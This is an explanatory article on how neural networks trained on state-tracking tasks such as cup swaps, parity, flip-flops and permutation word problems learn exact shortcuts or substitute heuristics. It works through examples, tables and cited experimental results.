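# Shortcuts and heuristics in neural networks trained to track state

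## What is a state-tracking task, and what counts as tracking the state?

In a state-tracking task, a neural network receives a sequence of changes and must output the situation that results once all of them have happened in order. Examples include following a chess game from its list of moves and working out what a variable contains after a series of assignments in a program. Researchers often study small artificial versions because a few lines of code can compute the right answer for any input, which lets them see exactly where a network goes wrong. Trained networks often score very well on these versions, but the score alone does not show what they have learned, because an easier question can have the same answer on most of the test inputs. Research on shortcuts and heuristics in state tracking tries to find out which question a network has learned to answer.

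Three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row from left to right, with a ball under A. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and middle again, then the middle and right again. The row goes from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA and then CAB, so the ball ends up in the middle. The table shows this game and two others that use the same four swaps in a different order (L, M and R stand for the left, middle and right places).

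| Order of swaps | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM, MR, LM, MR | ABC | BAC | BCA | CBA | CAB | middle |
| MR, LM, MR, LM | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | right |
| LM, LM, MR, MR | ABC | BAC | ABC | ACB | ABC | left |

Each row contains two left-middle swaps and two middle-right swaps, yet the ball finishes in a different place each time, so counting the swaps of each kind is not enough to locate it. The count does narrow down the final arrangement, because an even number of swaps can only produce ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number only the other three. This even-or-odd property is called the permutation parity. A player who tracked only the parity could guess the final arrangement correctly one time in three, instead of one in six.

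The game is also a benchmark in *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to test language models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read). The researchers note that each step is simple, but that a single missed update can make the whole computation go wrong.

### States, inputs and a rule

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe such tasks with a semiautomaton. It consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a rule δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol. From a starting state q₀ and inputs σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ, the states follow one after another:

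qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

In the cup game, Q is the set of the six arrangements, Σ is the set of possible swaps, and δ applies a swap to an arrangement. Four other tasks that recur throughout the research have the same structure.

The smallest state-tracking task is computing the parity of a bit string. The state is either 0 or 1 and starts at 0. Each 1 in the string flips it and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so the final state is 1 exactly when the string contains an odd number of ones. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare this to a world with a single light switch. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so counting the ones is enough to determine the final state.

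The flip-flop also has two states, but its inputs are write 0, write 1, and do nothing. The state is the last value written. Unlike a flip, which a second flip undoes, a write erases the old value. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a text-prediction task with write, ignore and read instructions, each followed by a bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the only correct continuation is 0.

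Permutation word problems generalise the cups. In a word problem, the task is to compute the product of a sequence of elements of a group, which is roughly a set of operations that can be chained together and undone. Here each input is a rearrangement of some objects, and the state is the single rearrangement equivalent to all the inputs so far. Three objects give 6 states (the group S₃) and five give 120 (S₅). Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write 42315 for the permutation that sends the first object to place 4, the second to place 2, and so on. If 42315 and then 12534 act on the row ABCDE, object A moves to place 4 and then to place 3, and the final row is DBAEC. The five-object problem gets attention because many other tasks, including the simulation of any finite automaton, reduce to it. Merrill and colleagues point out that it also occurs in ordinary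 prose, for example when a document lists swaps among five balls and the reader has to work out where ball 5 ends up.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, pose the task in English, using objects in boxes. The text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to twelve operations that change them. In an example from Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, the apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. The watch then goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2, and the apple moves to Box 1, which now holds the peach, the watch and the apple. The state is the contents of all seven boxes, but the question is about only one. If no operation touches that box, copying its opening description gives the right answer, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) treats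 such cases separately.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks these tasks by difficulty, according to the kind of variable assignment a programmer would write for each. The levels range from setting a constant once, through overwriting a variable (the flip-flop) and updating a variable based on its own value (parity), to swapping variables freely (S₅). The three-cup game is at the same level as parity because it can be built from counters modulo 2 and modulo 3.

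Under the strict definition in *Complex KDA* (2026), a network tracks the state only if the state can be recovered from its memory after every prefix of every input, including the empty prefix. The paper distinguishes tracking from recognition, which only requires determining whether the current state belongs to a chosen set. For example, if the only question about the cups is whether they are back at ABC, the answer after an odd number of swaps is always no, so a player can give it without following any of the cups.

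### How a network reads the sequence

A recurrent network holds a memory vector h and changes it at every input x with the same function g:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A recurrent network's update rule g has the same form as the semiautomaton's rule, so the network can simulate any semiautomaton whose rule g can represent. In principle, it can do this for inputs of any length, because it applies the same g at every step.

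A linear recurrent model, or state-space model, keeps the memory but restricts how it can change: hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, where Aₜ and Bₜ are matrices. This restriction speeds up training because the model can compute many steps in parallel, but it also means the model can track only what its permitted matrices can express. Merrill and colleagues proved that several popular designs, including Mamba, cannot solve the S₅ problem with a fixed number of layers, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

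A transformer doesn't carry such a memory vector from one input to the next. Each of its layers works on all positions at once. Attention gives every position a weighted mix of what the earlier positions hold, and a small network then processes each position on its own. The designer fixes the number of layers, so a six-layer transformer passes a list of a thousand swaps through the same six layers as a list of ten, and it cannot devote one layer to each swap. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, also stress that a transformer can go back to the whole input at every position and work out the state afresh, while a recurrent network must already have stored in h whatever it will need.

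### Labels and lengths

Training also depends on how much of the state the correct answers reveal. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare three formats on addition modulo m, which extends parity from two states to m. For the sequence 2 1 0 3 4 modulo 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The first format supervises only the final state, so the target is 0. The other two supervise every step, with all five totals either lined up with the inputs or written after them as a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, a transformer can read its own earlier totals when it produces the next one.

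For sums modulo 5 with up to 20 terms, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a transformer needed about 1,700 training examples with the chain of thought and about 2 million with the lined-up totals. When trained only on final answers, the transformer failed on all but the smallest problems, while recurrent networks did much better.

When only the end of each sequence is labeled, more wrong rules fit the labels than when every step is labeled, because a rule is tested once per sequence instead of at every position. Labels can also give less information by revealing only part of the state at each step, such as the position of the ball but not the order of the cups.

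The training length is the length of the longest input in training, and length generalization means giving correct answers on longer inputs. In their automata experiments, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 symbols. They used at most a million sequences, whereas parity alone has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) inputs of that length, so the transformers could not have memorised all the answers. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length for every finite semiautomaton they tried, including S₅. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply in the tests on longer sequences, which covered parity and bracket matching, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, still answered perfectly.

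### Three things that go by the name of shortcut

In machine learning, a "shortcut" usually means a rule that works for the wrong reasons. On the project page for *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier that recognises a cow by the colour of the grass behind it. They use the word in a different sense, which implies no criticism.

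Step-by-step tracking computes each intermediate state in turn. For the first game in the table, it computes BAC, BCA, CBA and then CAB, taking one sequential step per swap.

An exact shortcut computes the true state in fewer sequential steps than the input has symbols, and is correct on every input up to a given length. For parity, a model can add up all the bits at once and check whether the total is odd. For the cups, it can first work out what each pair of swaps does. Swaps one and two together move the left cup to the right end and shift the other two left, and swaps three and four do the same. A second step combines the two results to give CAB, without producing the intermediate rows BAC and CBA. Tang and colleagues describe a similar choice for the boxes, where a model may update the contents of every box as it reads, or wait for the query and then gather the information relevant to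 the box named. Waiting is acceptable as long as the answer is always right.

A heuristic is a rule that agrees with the true state on most training inputs but not on all possible inputs. It correctly answers a substitute question. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, give an unusually clear example of substitution, though one with low accuracy on the exact state. They trained transformers with a label at each of 100 positions, and their results show that labels at every step do not rule out substitution. One network was trained on the twelve even permutations of four objects, which fall into three classes of four. It found the right class 99.96% of the time from position 17 onwards. It found the exact state 24.98% of the time, as expected from guessing within the class. Their networks for three objects behaved like the player who only counts swaps. When they had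 the parity right, they named the right arrangement in about a third of cases.

A rule that is right on only 25% of test inputs is clearly not tracking the state. A rule that is right on 99.9% is harder to catch. A single valid input on which it gives the wrong state is enough to show that it isn't tracking the state either, but no practical number of correct answers can prove that no such input exists. In the flip-flop experiments of Liu and colleagues, transformers could appear perfect on new sequences from the training distribution and still make occasional errors on sequences of the same length with unusually many or unusually few "ignore" instructions. An LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs.

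A wrong answer is convincing evidence of a heuristic only if it occurs within the training length. A network that doubles the number of consecutive updates it has combined at each layer covers 64 updates in six layers. If it fails at the 65th, it has too few layers, and the failure doesn't show that it was computing something other than the state.

The same procedure can be an exact shortcut or a heuristic. A network that solves parity by counting ones must also convert each count into odd or even. For strings of 100 bits, counting is an exact shortcut if this conversion is correct for every total from 0 to 100, and a heuristic if it is correct only for the totals that appeared in training. With fair random bits, a string of this length almost never contains ninety ones, so the network may learn the conversion only for common counts. Liu and colleagues found that transformers lost accuracy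 on parity when the number of ones was unusual.

Whether a method counts as full tracking also depends on what the task requires as an answer. Suppose a player follows the ball through every swap but ignores which of the other two cups is which. This is full tracking if the task is to find the ball. But if the task is to give the order of the cups, the player can only narrow the answer to two arrangements, so the method is a heuristic even though the player updates a memory at every swap.

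A wrong answer shows only that the network does not always compute the state, and the error could follow no pattern. To identify what the network computes instead, one needs a candidate rule that fails on the same inputs as the network and gives the same wrong answers.

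## What easier questions can stand in for the one the task asks?

A network that isn't tracking the state is probably following a rule that takes less computation than the true one and usually gives the same answer. Such a rule might drop one of the task's conditions, ignore the order of the inputs, use only the last few inputs, or rely on a feature that correlates with the answer, such as the length of the sequence. One rule can do several of these things at once.

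### How a wrong rule survives training

Let f be the function that the task defines, so that f(x) is the correct answer for every input x, and let g be a substitute. The training inputs come from some distribution D, such as random bit strings of length 100. The important quantity is how often the two functions disagree on inputs from D:

ε = P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) for x drawn from D

A network that computes g makes errors at rate ε on new inputs from D. If ε is one in 100,000, the network is 99.999% accurate, and most test sets are too small to include any of its errors. The training set may also be too small to include an input on which f and g disagree. The probability that N independent training examples include no such input is (1 − ε)^N, which is about 90% for this ε and 10,000 examples. In that case both functions fit every label, so the labels do not favour f over g.

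A larger training set will contain some disagreements, but they barely affect the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss for each example is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. Suppose a network always gives 99.9% to g's answer. Each disagreement then has a loss of about 6.9, but together the disagreements add only 0.00007 to the average over all examples. Raising the network's confidence from 99.9% to 99.95% on the other examples would lower the average loss by about 0.0005, seven times as much as fixing the disagreements would.

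*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compares the losses of a correct and an incorrect network. The task uses strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, or n a's followed by n b's. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. Once the b's begin, it must keep predicting b until there are as many b's as a's, and then predict the end of the string. The state is the number of a's not yet matched by a b. This number has no upper limit, so no finite semiautomaton covers every n.

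The researchers set the weights of one small LSTM by hand so that it counts correctly for any n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings. The best of these was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it accepted strings with one b too few. One of its memory values rose with each a and fell with each b, as a counter should, but the value didn't quite reach 73 and dropped slightly below zero towards the end of the string.

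The hand-built network and the trained one had the same training loss, 0.358, even though the trained network made only 77% of the predictable predictions correctly on strings up to n = 1,500. The losses matched because long strings were extremely rare. The random process that generated the strings added another pair of symbols with probability 0.7, so a string with n of 73 or more had probability 0.7⁷³, or about one in 200 billion. The longest training string had n = 21. The trained network succeeded up to n = 72 and failed beyond that, but its success is less impressive because the researchers chose it for its low loss on validation strings with n from 22 to 71.

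Another LSTM, trained for longer, reached a slightly lower loss than the perfect network (0.357) but a test accuracy of only about 65%. A network can reach that lower loss by fitting accidental frequencies in the training sample. Penalising large weights, a common way to encourage simpler solutions, doesn't help here because the hand-built counter needs large weights. With one such penalty, the counter's total was about 250, compared with 17 for the trained network. A penalty on the number of bits needed to write down the weights ranked the perfect network first, but ordinary gradient-based training can't minimise that penalty because it changes in jumps as the weights change.

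### Broader questions

A string of brackets is properly nested if every closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening bracket and no opening bracket is left unpaired. To check this, one can track the number of open brackets, which must never fall below zero and must be zero at the end. Dropping the first requirement leaves a broader question, whether the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The answer is yes for every nested string, but also for some that are not nested, such as "())(".

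Of the 64 strings of six brackets, 20 have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and only 5 of those are correctly nested. For n pairs, the number of equal-count strings is C(2n, n), the number of ways to choose which n of the 2n places hold opening brackets. An equal-count string that is not nested has a first closing bracket with no partner. Flipping every bracket up to and including that one gives a string with n + 1 opening brackets and n − 1 closing ones, and every string with those counts arises in this way exactly once. So C(2n, n + 1) equal-count strings are not nested, which is 15 for three pairs. This leaves C(2n, n)/(n + 1) nested strings, so the nested share of the equal-count strings is 1/(n + 1).

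The table shows how often the counting rule gives the wrong answer, depending on how a tester draws the strings.

| Pairs | Equal-count strings | Nested strings | Errors on all strings of this length | Errors on equal-count strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 23% | 75% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 16,796 | 16% | 91% |
| 50 | about 10²⁹ | about 2 × 10²⁷ | 8% | 98% |

Counting seems to get better with length when the test strings are drawn from all strings, because long random strings rarely have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but it seems to get worse when they are drawn only from equal-count strings. Many tests instead use half nested and half non-nested strings. With ten pairs of brackets, counting then scores about 92% if the non-nested half is random, and exactly 50% if that half consists of equal-count strings. A report that a network recognises nested brackets with 92%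 accuracy therefore means little unless it describes the strings the network had to reject.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that random strings are often so unlike the valid ones that a network can reject them without learning the underlying rule. They therefore draw only half of their invalid strings at random and create the other half by making a few random edits to valid strings. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol.

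Even this can miss a particular substitute. With one kind of bracket, a single edit to a nested string always makes the counts unequal, so the counting rule correctly rejects the result. The rule wrongly accepts a string only after at least two edits, such as turning "()" into ")(". A tester with a specific g in mind can do better by searching for inputs where f and g disagree.

In Cycle Navigation, a state-tracking task from Butoi and colleagues, networks may have partly judged whether the input had the right format instead of whether its answer was correct. The input is a list of left, right and stay moves on a ring of five positions, followed by a digit, and the network must accept it if the digit is the correct final position. The best simple recurrent network, LSTM and transformer all stopped at 93% accuracy, and all three architectures struggled with inputs that had the right format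 but the wrong digit. This would be expected if the networks relied partly on checking the format, but the researchers didn't test that explanation directly. Larger models, more training data and more of these difficult inputs did not solve the problem.

Butoi and colleagues note that recurrent networks scored perfectly in an earlier study of a related task, where they had to output the final position themselves. A format check is useless in that version because the input contains no proposed answer. So the form of the question can determine which substitutes are available, even when the underlying updates are the same.

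### Counting without regard to order

The bracket-counting rule also ignores the order of symbols, so it gives the same answer for every rearrangement of them. Such a rule can be correct for parity but not for tracking the three cups.

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible case of order-blind counting. The input is a shuffled list of clauses such as "a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = +b", in which every variable is either 1 or −1. The network must give the value of each variable. One way is to follow the chain from a to b to c to d, which gives 1, −1, −1 and 1. The value of the last variable can also be found without following the chain, because it depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd. Here there are two, so d is 1. The last variable is easy to identify because it appears only once, whereas the others appear twice.

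The researchers trained two transformers, BERT and ALBERT (which reuses the same layer many times), on chains of 12 variables. Both learned the last variable before almost all the others, which would be odd if they were working through the chain in order. The researchers suggest the models were "perhaps" counting the minus signs. This is a plausible guess based on the learning curves, but they didn't look inside the networks for such a count.

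If the guess is right, the count is an exact shortcut for the last variable, since it gives the correct value for every input the task allows. It becomes a heuristic when the inputs change. Suppose the list is "a = +1; b = −a; b = −a", with one clause written twice. Its two minus signs suggest 1, but b is −1. Zhang and colleagues list other changes that would break the count, such as redundant clauses and two separate chains in one input.

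The count also doesn't help with the variables in the middle of the chain. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave networks labels for the first five variables and the last one, then tested them on all 12. Despite the extra label, these networks did worse on the variables just after the fifth than networks given labels for only the first five. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the shortcut had interfered with learning to follow the chain.

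In a second version of the task, the values and operations come from the group of six permutations of the three cups. Order matters there, so counting cannot determine the last value. Counting can still determine the permutation's parity, and researchers have found networks that rely on parity.

Counting also has a counterpart in arithmetic. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on problems such as "m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, what is b?" The networks had to answer without writing down intermediate values, and all arithmetic was modulo 23. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the network solved every problem of up to five steps, the most it had seen in training, and 99% of those with six. When the training data also contained shuffled equations, accuracy on five-step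 problems was about 40%.

Lin and colleagues traced the errors to equations that subtract a variable. In the example above, a network can find b without computing m or z by adding the numbers with their signs: 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22. The order of the equations doesn't affect this sum. Suppose the second equation is instead z = 11 − m. Then m is 11, z is 0, and b is still 22, but adding the numbers gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, which is 21 modulo 23. The minus sign in front of m should reverse the signs of both 16 and −5, but the shortcut leaves them unchanged.

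On five-step problems with the equations in order of calculation, the network trained on shuffled equations scored 92% when no equation subtracted a variable. It scored 20% when one did and 4% when two did, which is about the score expected from guessing among the 23 possible answers.

Unlike the faulty LSTM counter, this rule often disagreed with the correct one on the training data. Each step after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so chaining works for 75% of two-step problems but only 32% (0.75⁴) of five-step problems, ignoring answers that are right by chance. The correct rule should therefore have had a clearly lower loss. A substitute can evidently persist even when it is often wrong, if training doesn't find a way to compute the correct answer.

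The network was also doing more than chaining. It scored 83% on three-step problems with one subtracted variable, and pure chaining would get nearly all of these wrong. Lin and colleagues compared accuracies but did not check whether the wrong answers were the ones that chaining would give. Their other evidence comes from a larger network already trained on ordinary text. They used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal activations with those from a slightly different problem, to see which ones affected the answer. The activations at a variable's position mattered when an equation subtracted that variable. In the other types of equation, only the activations at the numbers and at the output had an effect. This fits the idea that the network chains the numbers when it can.

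The larger network's errors were also much harder to notice. On five-step problems in the order of calculation, it scored 97% when three variables were subtracted and 5% when all four were. Only one in 256 five-step problems subtracts all four, so this failure lowers overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Reading only the end of the input

A network can also save work by reading only the last k inputs. This works well if some inputs make all earlier ones irrelevant, as every write does in the flip-flop task.

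Suppose each input resets the state with probability r, independently of the others. The probability that the last k inputs include at least one reset is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If each input resets the state with probability r = 0.2, the last k = 20 inputs include a reset in 98.8% of cases, and a network that sees only those inputs can then determine the state. If there are two equally likely states, guessing in the remaining cases brings its accuracy to 99.4%. To miss the last reset less than 0.1% of the time, the network would have to read the last 31 inputs, or the last 688 if r = 0.01.

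The formula doesn't include the length of the sequence. If resets stay equally common, a network that reads only the last 20 inputs does as well on a sequence of 10,000 symbols as on one of 100, so good results on longer inputs are no evidence against a suffix rule. Making resets rarer is a better test. With r = 0.02, the last 20 inputs contain a reset in only 33% of cases. Looped transformers, which pass the input through the same layers repeatedly, can also learn to rely on a suffix.

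A series of inputs can also make everything before it irrelevant. Liu and colleagues include a task in which the state is a position in a row of squares, and a move into the wall at either end has no effect. In a row of nine squares, no single move is enough to determine the position, but eight consecutive moves to the right lead to the right-hand end from any starting square. A network could then ignore everything that happened before those eight moves.

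Permutations never lose information about the earlier arrangement, since each one can be undone by another. Suppose the last two swaps of the cups are left-middle and middle-right. The six arrangements that could have come before them lead to six different final arrangements. If the first six were equally likely, the final six are too, so the last two swaps give no information about which one is correct. The same is true of the last 20 or 200 swaps, as long as all six arrangements were equally likely before them. A network that scores well above chance on such inputs must be using something besides the suffix.

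### Position and other clues

A network can use position in the sequence as a clue to the state. If every input in the cup game is a single swap, the position determines the permutation parity, so the network can narrow the six possible arrangements to three without knowing which cups moved.

In some tasks, a network can score perfectly using position alone. One example is the language (abab)*, whose strings repeat "abab" any number of times. The network must report after each symbol whether the string so far is a whole number of repeats. If every training string follows the pattern, the answer is yes after symbols 4, 8, 12 and so on, so the network can ignore the letters. Here ε is exactly zero, so no amount of training data from this distribution can distinguish the positional rule from the true one. A string such as "abbb" can, because the positional rule wrongly accepts it.

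Butoi and colleagues include a similar language, in which valid strings repeat "01", and they do train on invalid strings. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The best transformer scored 86%, while the best simple recurrent network and the best LSTM scored 100%. The transformer did worst on invalid strings only one or two edits away from a valid one. These strings follow the pattern almost everywhere, so a network has to detect a single break in it.

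A rule that uses very little of the input can also be completely correct. In the Even Pairs task, the network must decide whether a bit string changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 an even number of times. The number of changes is even exactly when the first and last bits are the same, so comparing those two bits is enough, however long the string is. In tests by Butoi and colleagues, the best transformer scored 100% on Even Pairs and only 60% on ordinary parity. The researchers didn't establish how the transformer solved Even Pairs, so it may not have tracked the changes one by one.

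The clearest example of a network relying on a correlated feature comes from a task about graphs. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer a list of one-way links between 24 nodes and asked whether a path led from one given node to another. The links come in no particular order, so this isn't strictly a state-tracking task, but solving it also involves following the links and repeatedly updating a record of which nodes are reachable.

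In the training data, each graph had 24 random links. Half of the questions were about nodes with a path of one to four links between them, and the other half were about nodes in separate parts of the graph. The transformer answered about 80% of the questions correctly. It was right every time a path existed and about 60% of the time when none did.

Abbe and colleagues found a much simpler rule that does about as well, scoring about 82%. It answers "not connected" if the starting node has no outgoing links or the destination has no incoming ones, and "connected" otherwise. Having both kinds of link is a broader condition than being connected, since every path needs both but having both doesn't guarantee a path. When the transformer answered "not connected", one of these links was almost always missing.

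The researchers also tested the same transformer on graphs made entirely of cycles. These graphs again had 24 nodes and 24 links, so the inputs were no longer than before. Every node in a cycle has one link in and one link out, so the simple rule always gives the answer "connected". The transformer always gave that answer too, and its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance. It failed even when a path of only two links would have settled the question. This is stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy on subtracted variables, because the candidate rule predicts both when the network fails and which answers it gives.

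Abbe and colleagues also propose a measure, called the globality degree, of how much of the input a network must use to do better than chance. It is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that give useful information about the answer when combined with a count of how often each token occurs. For the parity of a whole bit string it is zero, because the count of ones already gives the answer. The measure is low whenever counting symbols or looking at a few fixed places is enough for a better-than-chance guess, so it covers many of the easy substitutes. A low value doesn't mean that these substitutes are always right.

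Abbe and colleagues created a task with a high globality degree using graphs with either two cycles of n nodes or one cycle of 2n nodes. The network had to decide whether two nodes were connected. In the larger cycle, the two nodes were always n links apart. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so they give no clue to the answer. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved that training fails on a related task with three cycles, under certain technical assumptions. If the conjecture is right, removing every easy clue from the training data can leave a network unable to learn the task.

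## Can a network skip the steps and still compute the exact state?

A network that finds an exact shortcut can compute the true state with less work, without switching to an easier question. Transformers need such shortcuts for long inputs because information in them moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a transformer that computes each state from the previous one has to put every new state in a later layer, and it eventually runs out of layers.

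### Eight updates in three rounds

Suppose we rearrange a row of three cups, ABC, eight times. The rearrangements, written as lists of destinations like 42315 earlier, are 213, 231, 132, 321, 312, 213, 231 and 213. Applying them one at a time takes eight sequential steps, because each row depends on the previous one.

An associative scan combines the rearrangements with each other before applying any of them to the cups. When 213 is followed by 231, place 1 goes to 2 and then to 3, place 2 goes to 1 and then back to 2, and place 3 stays at 3 and then goes to 1, so the combined rearrangement is 321. In round 1, every position combines its own update with the one just before it. In round 2, it combines that result with the result from two positions earlier, which covers four updates. In round 3, it combines its result with the one from four positions earlier, which covers all eight.

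| Position | Update | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Row of cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 213 | 213 | 213 | BAC |
| 2 | 231 | 321 | 321 | 321 | CBA |
| 3 | 132 | 321 | 231 | 231 | CAB |
| 4 | 321 | 312 | 213 | 213 | BAC |
| 5 | 312 | 213 | 312 | 132 | ACB |
| 6 | 213 | 321 | 132 | 231 | CAB |
| 7 | 231 | 321 | 231 | 312 | BCA |
| 8 | 213 | 132 | 231 | 321 | CBA |

At position 8, round 1 merges updates 7 and 8 into 132. Round 2 puts this after the 321 from position 6, which covers updates 5 and 6, and gets 231. Round 3 puts that after the 213 from position 4, which covers the first four updates, and gets 321. Applying 321 to ABC gives CBA, the same row as applying the eight updates one at a time.

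The scan works because combining rearrangements is associative, meaning the grouping can change as long as the order doesn't. Each intermediate result describes what a stretch of updates does to any row, so a network can compute it without the row that the stretch starts from. The scan does more work in total, with 17 combinations instead of eight applications, but the combinations within a round don't depend on each other, so they can all happen at once. For n updates, the scan takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, which is 7 for a hundred updates, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million.

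### One layer per round

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run this scan with one layer per round, for any finite semiautomaton. Every position stores a list of destinations like the ones in the table. In each layer, one attention head copies the position's own list, and another copies the list from an earlier position, which is 1 position back in the first layer, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. A small network after the attention heads combines the two lists.

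The construction needs 2|Q| + 2 numbers at each position in the sequence, where |Q| is the number of states. Tracking a ball under three cups therefore takes eight numbers per position. Six of them form two lists of three, and the other two are coordinates that mark the position as a point on a circle. Looking back a fixed distance then means rotating that point by a fixed angle.

The same scan can combine updates that aren't reversible. In the flip-flop, "write 0" is the list that sends both states to 0, and "do nothing" is the list that leaves each state where it is.

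A network with very few layers could store the answer to every possible input, but it would have to be enormously wide. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Their proof also builds a separate network for each maximum length, because the number of layers, the angles and the sharpness of the attention all depend on that length. A seven-layer network of this kind computes the exact state for up to 128 updates.

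### When the number of layers can stay fixed

Some tasks don't need more layers as the input grows. One layer is enough for parity because attention can average all the bits so far, and the small network can then work out whether the resulting count is odd or even. One layer is also enough for the flip-flop if attention picks out the most recent write.

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) extends this idea to more complicated tasks. It shows that every finite semiautomaton can be built from flip-flops and simple groups, which don't break down into smaller groups. The parts form a cascade, where each part receives only the input and the states of the parts before it. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) compares this arrangement to stacked network layers with skip connections, which carry earlier information past a layer. A semiautomaton is solvable if the only groups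 it needs are counters modulo a prime number. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for each solvable semiautomaton.

A toy car on a ring of three places illustrates how this works. The inputs are "advance", which moves the car one place in the direction it faces, and "reverse", which turns it around. The car has six states, three places times two directions, with the same structure as the six arrangements of three cups. Order matters, since "advance" then "reverse" leaves the car in a different place from "reverse" then "advance".

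Suppose the car starts at place 0 and the inputs are advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance. One counter finds whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even, which gives the car's direction at every step. The four advances therefore count as +1, +1, −1 and +1. A second counter adds these modulo 3 and gets 2, the car's final place. The order of the numbers doesn't affect either counter's sum, but together the counters solve a task in which the order of the inputs matters.

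A network that learned only the counter for reversals could compute the car's direction but would have to guess among three places. Zhang and Li's networks for three objects had the same limitation, behaving as if they had learned only the parity. An exact shortcut can therefore behave like a heuristic when a network has learned only part of it.

A fixed number of layers can still be large. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the general bound on the number of layers grows roughly as |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states, and the width grows exponentially with |Q|. The small networks that convert totals into remainders also need more neurons for longer inputs, because they have to store an answer for every possible total. With a periodic activation function such as a sine wave, they wouldn't need the extra neurons, but ordinary transformers don't use one.

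For a bounded gridworld, a row of squares with a wall at each end, Liu and colleagues found a solution that needs only two layers, regardless of the number of squares or the length of the input. Suppose the squares are numbered 0 to 3, and a car starts at 0, then moves right four times and left twice. Adding up the moves gives 2, but the correct position is 1 because the wall blocked the fourth move. The car last touched a wall at square 3, and adding the moves since then gives 3 − 2 = 1.

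In the two-layer solution, the first layer adds up the moves and the second finds the most recent contact with a wall, so the network can ignore everything before that contact. The exact result assumes a pooling operation that standard transformers lack. Without that operation, the construction needs a much wider or somewhat deeper network at each position.

### What training found

Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds solutions like these. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 semiautomata: nine counters or combinations of counters, seven groups in which order matters, two gridworlds, and nested brackets of two kinds. They labeled every position with the correct state, trained 20 networks for each task and depth, and measured the share of positions that each network got right on new sequences.

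The table shows part of the results, in per cent.

| Task | States | Best, 2 layers | Best, 7 layers | Median, 7 layers | Best, 13 layers | Median, 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 84.8 | 100 | 90.4 |
| Row of nine squares | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Car on a ring of three | 6 | 27.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | 35.4 | 90.9 | 60.0 | 99.7 | 88.2 |
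| All permutations of four objects | 24 | 17.6 | 50.8 | 36.6 | 99.9 | 91.0 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 23.1 | 100 | 77.2 | 100 | 100 |
| All permutations of five objects | 120 | 11.8 | 32.8 | 29.4 | 99.3 | 91.2 |

The results broadly agree with the theory. Two layers were enough for the gridworld, and the tasks in which order matters needed more. Some attention heads in trained gridworld networks also attended to the latest contact with a wall, as in the two-layer solution, though Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks follow their proofs in general.

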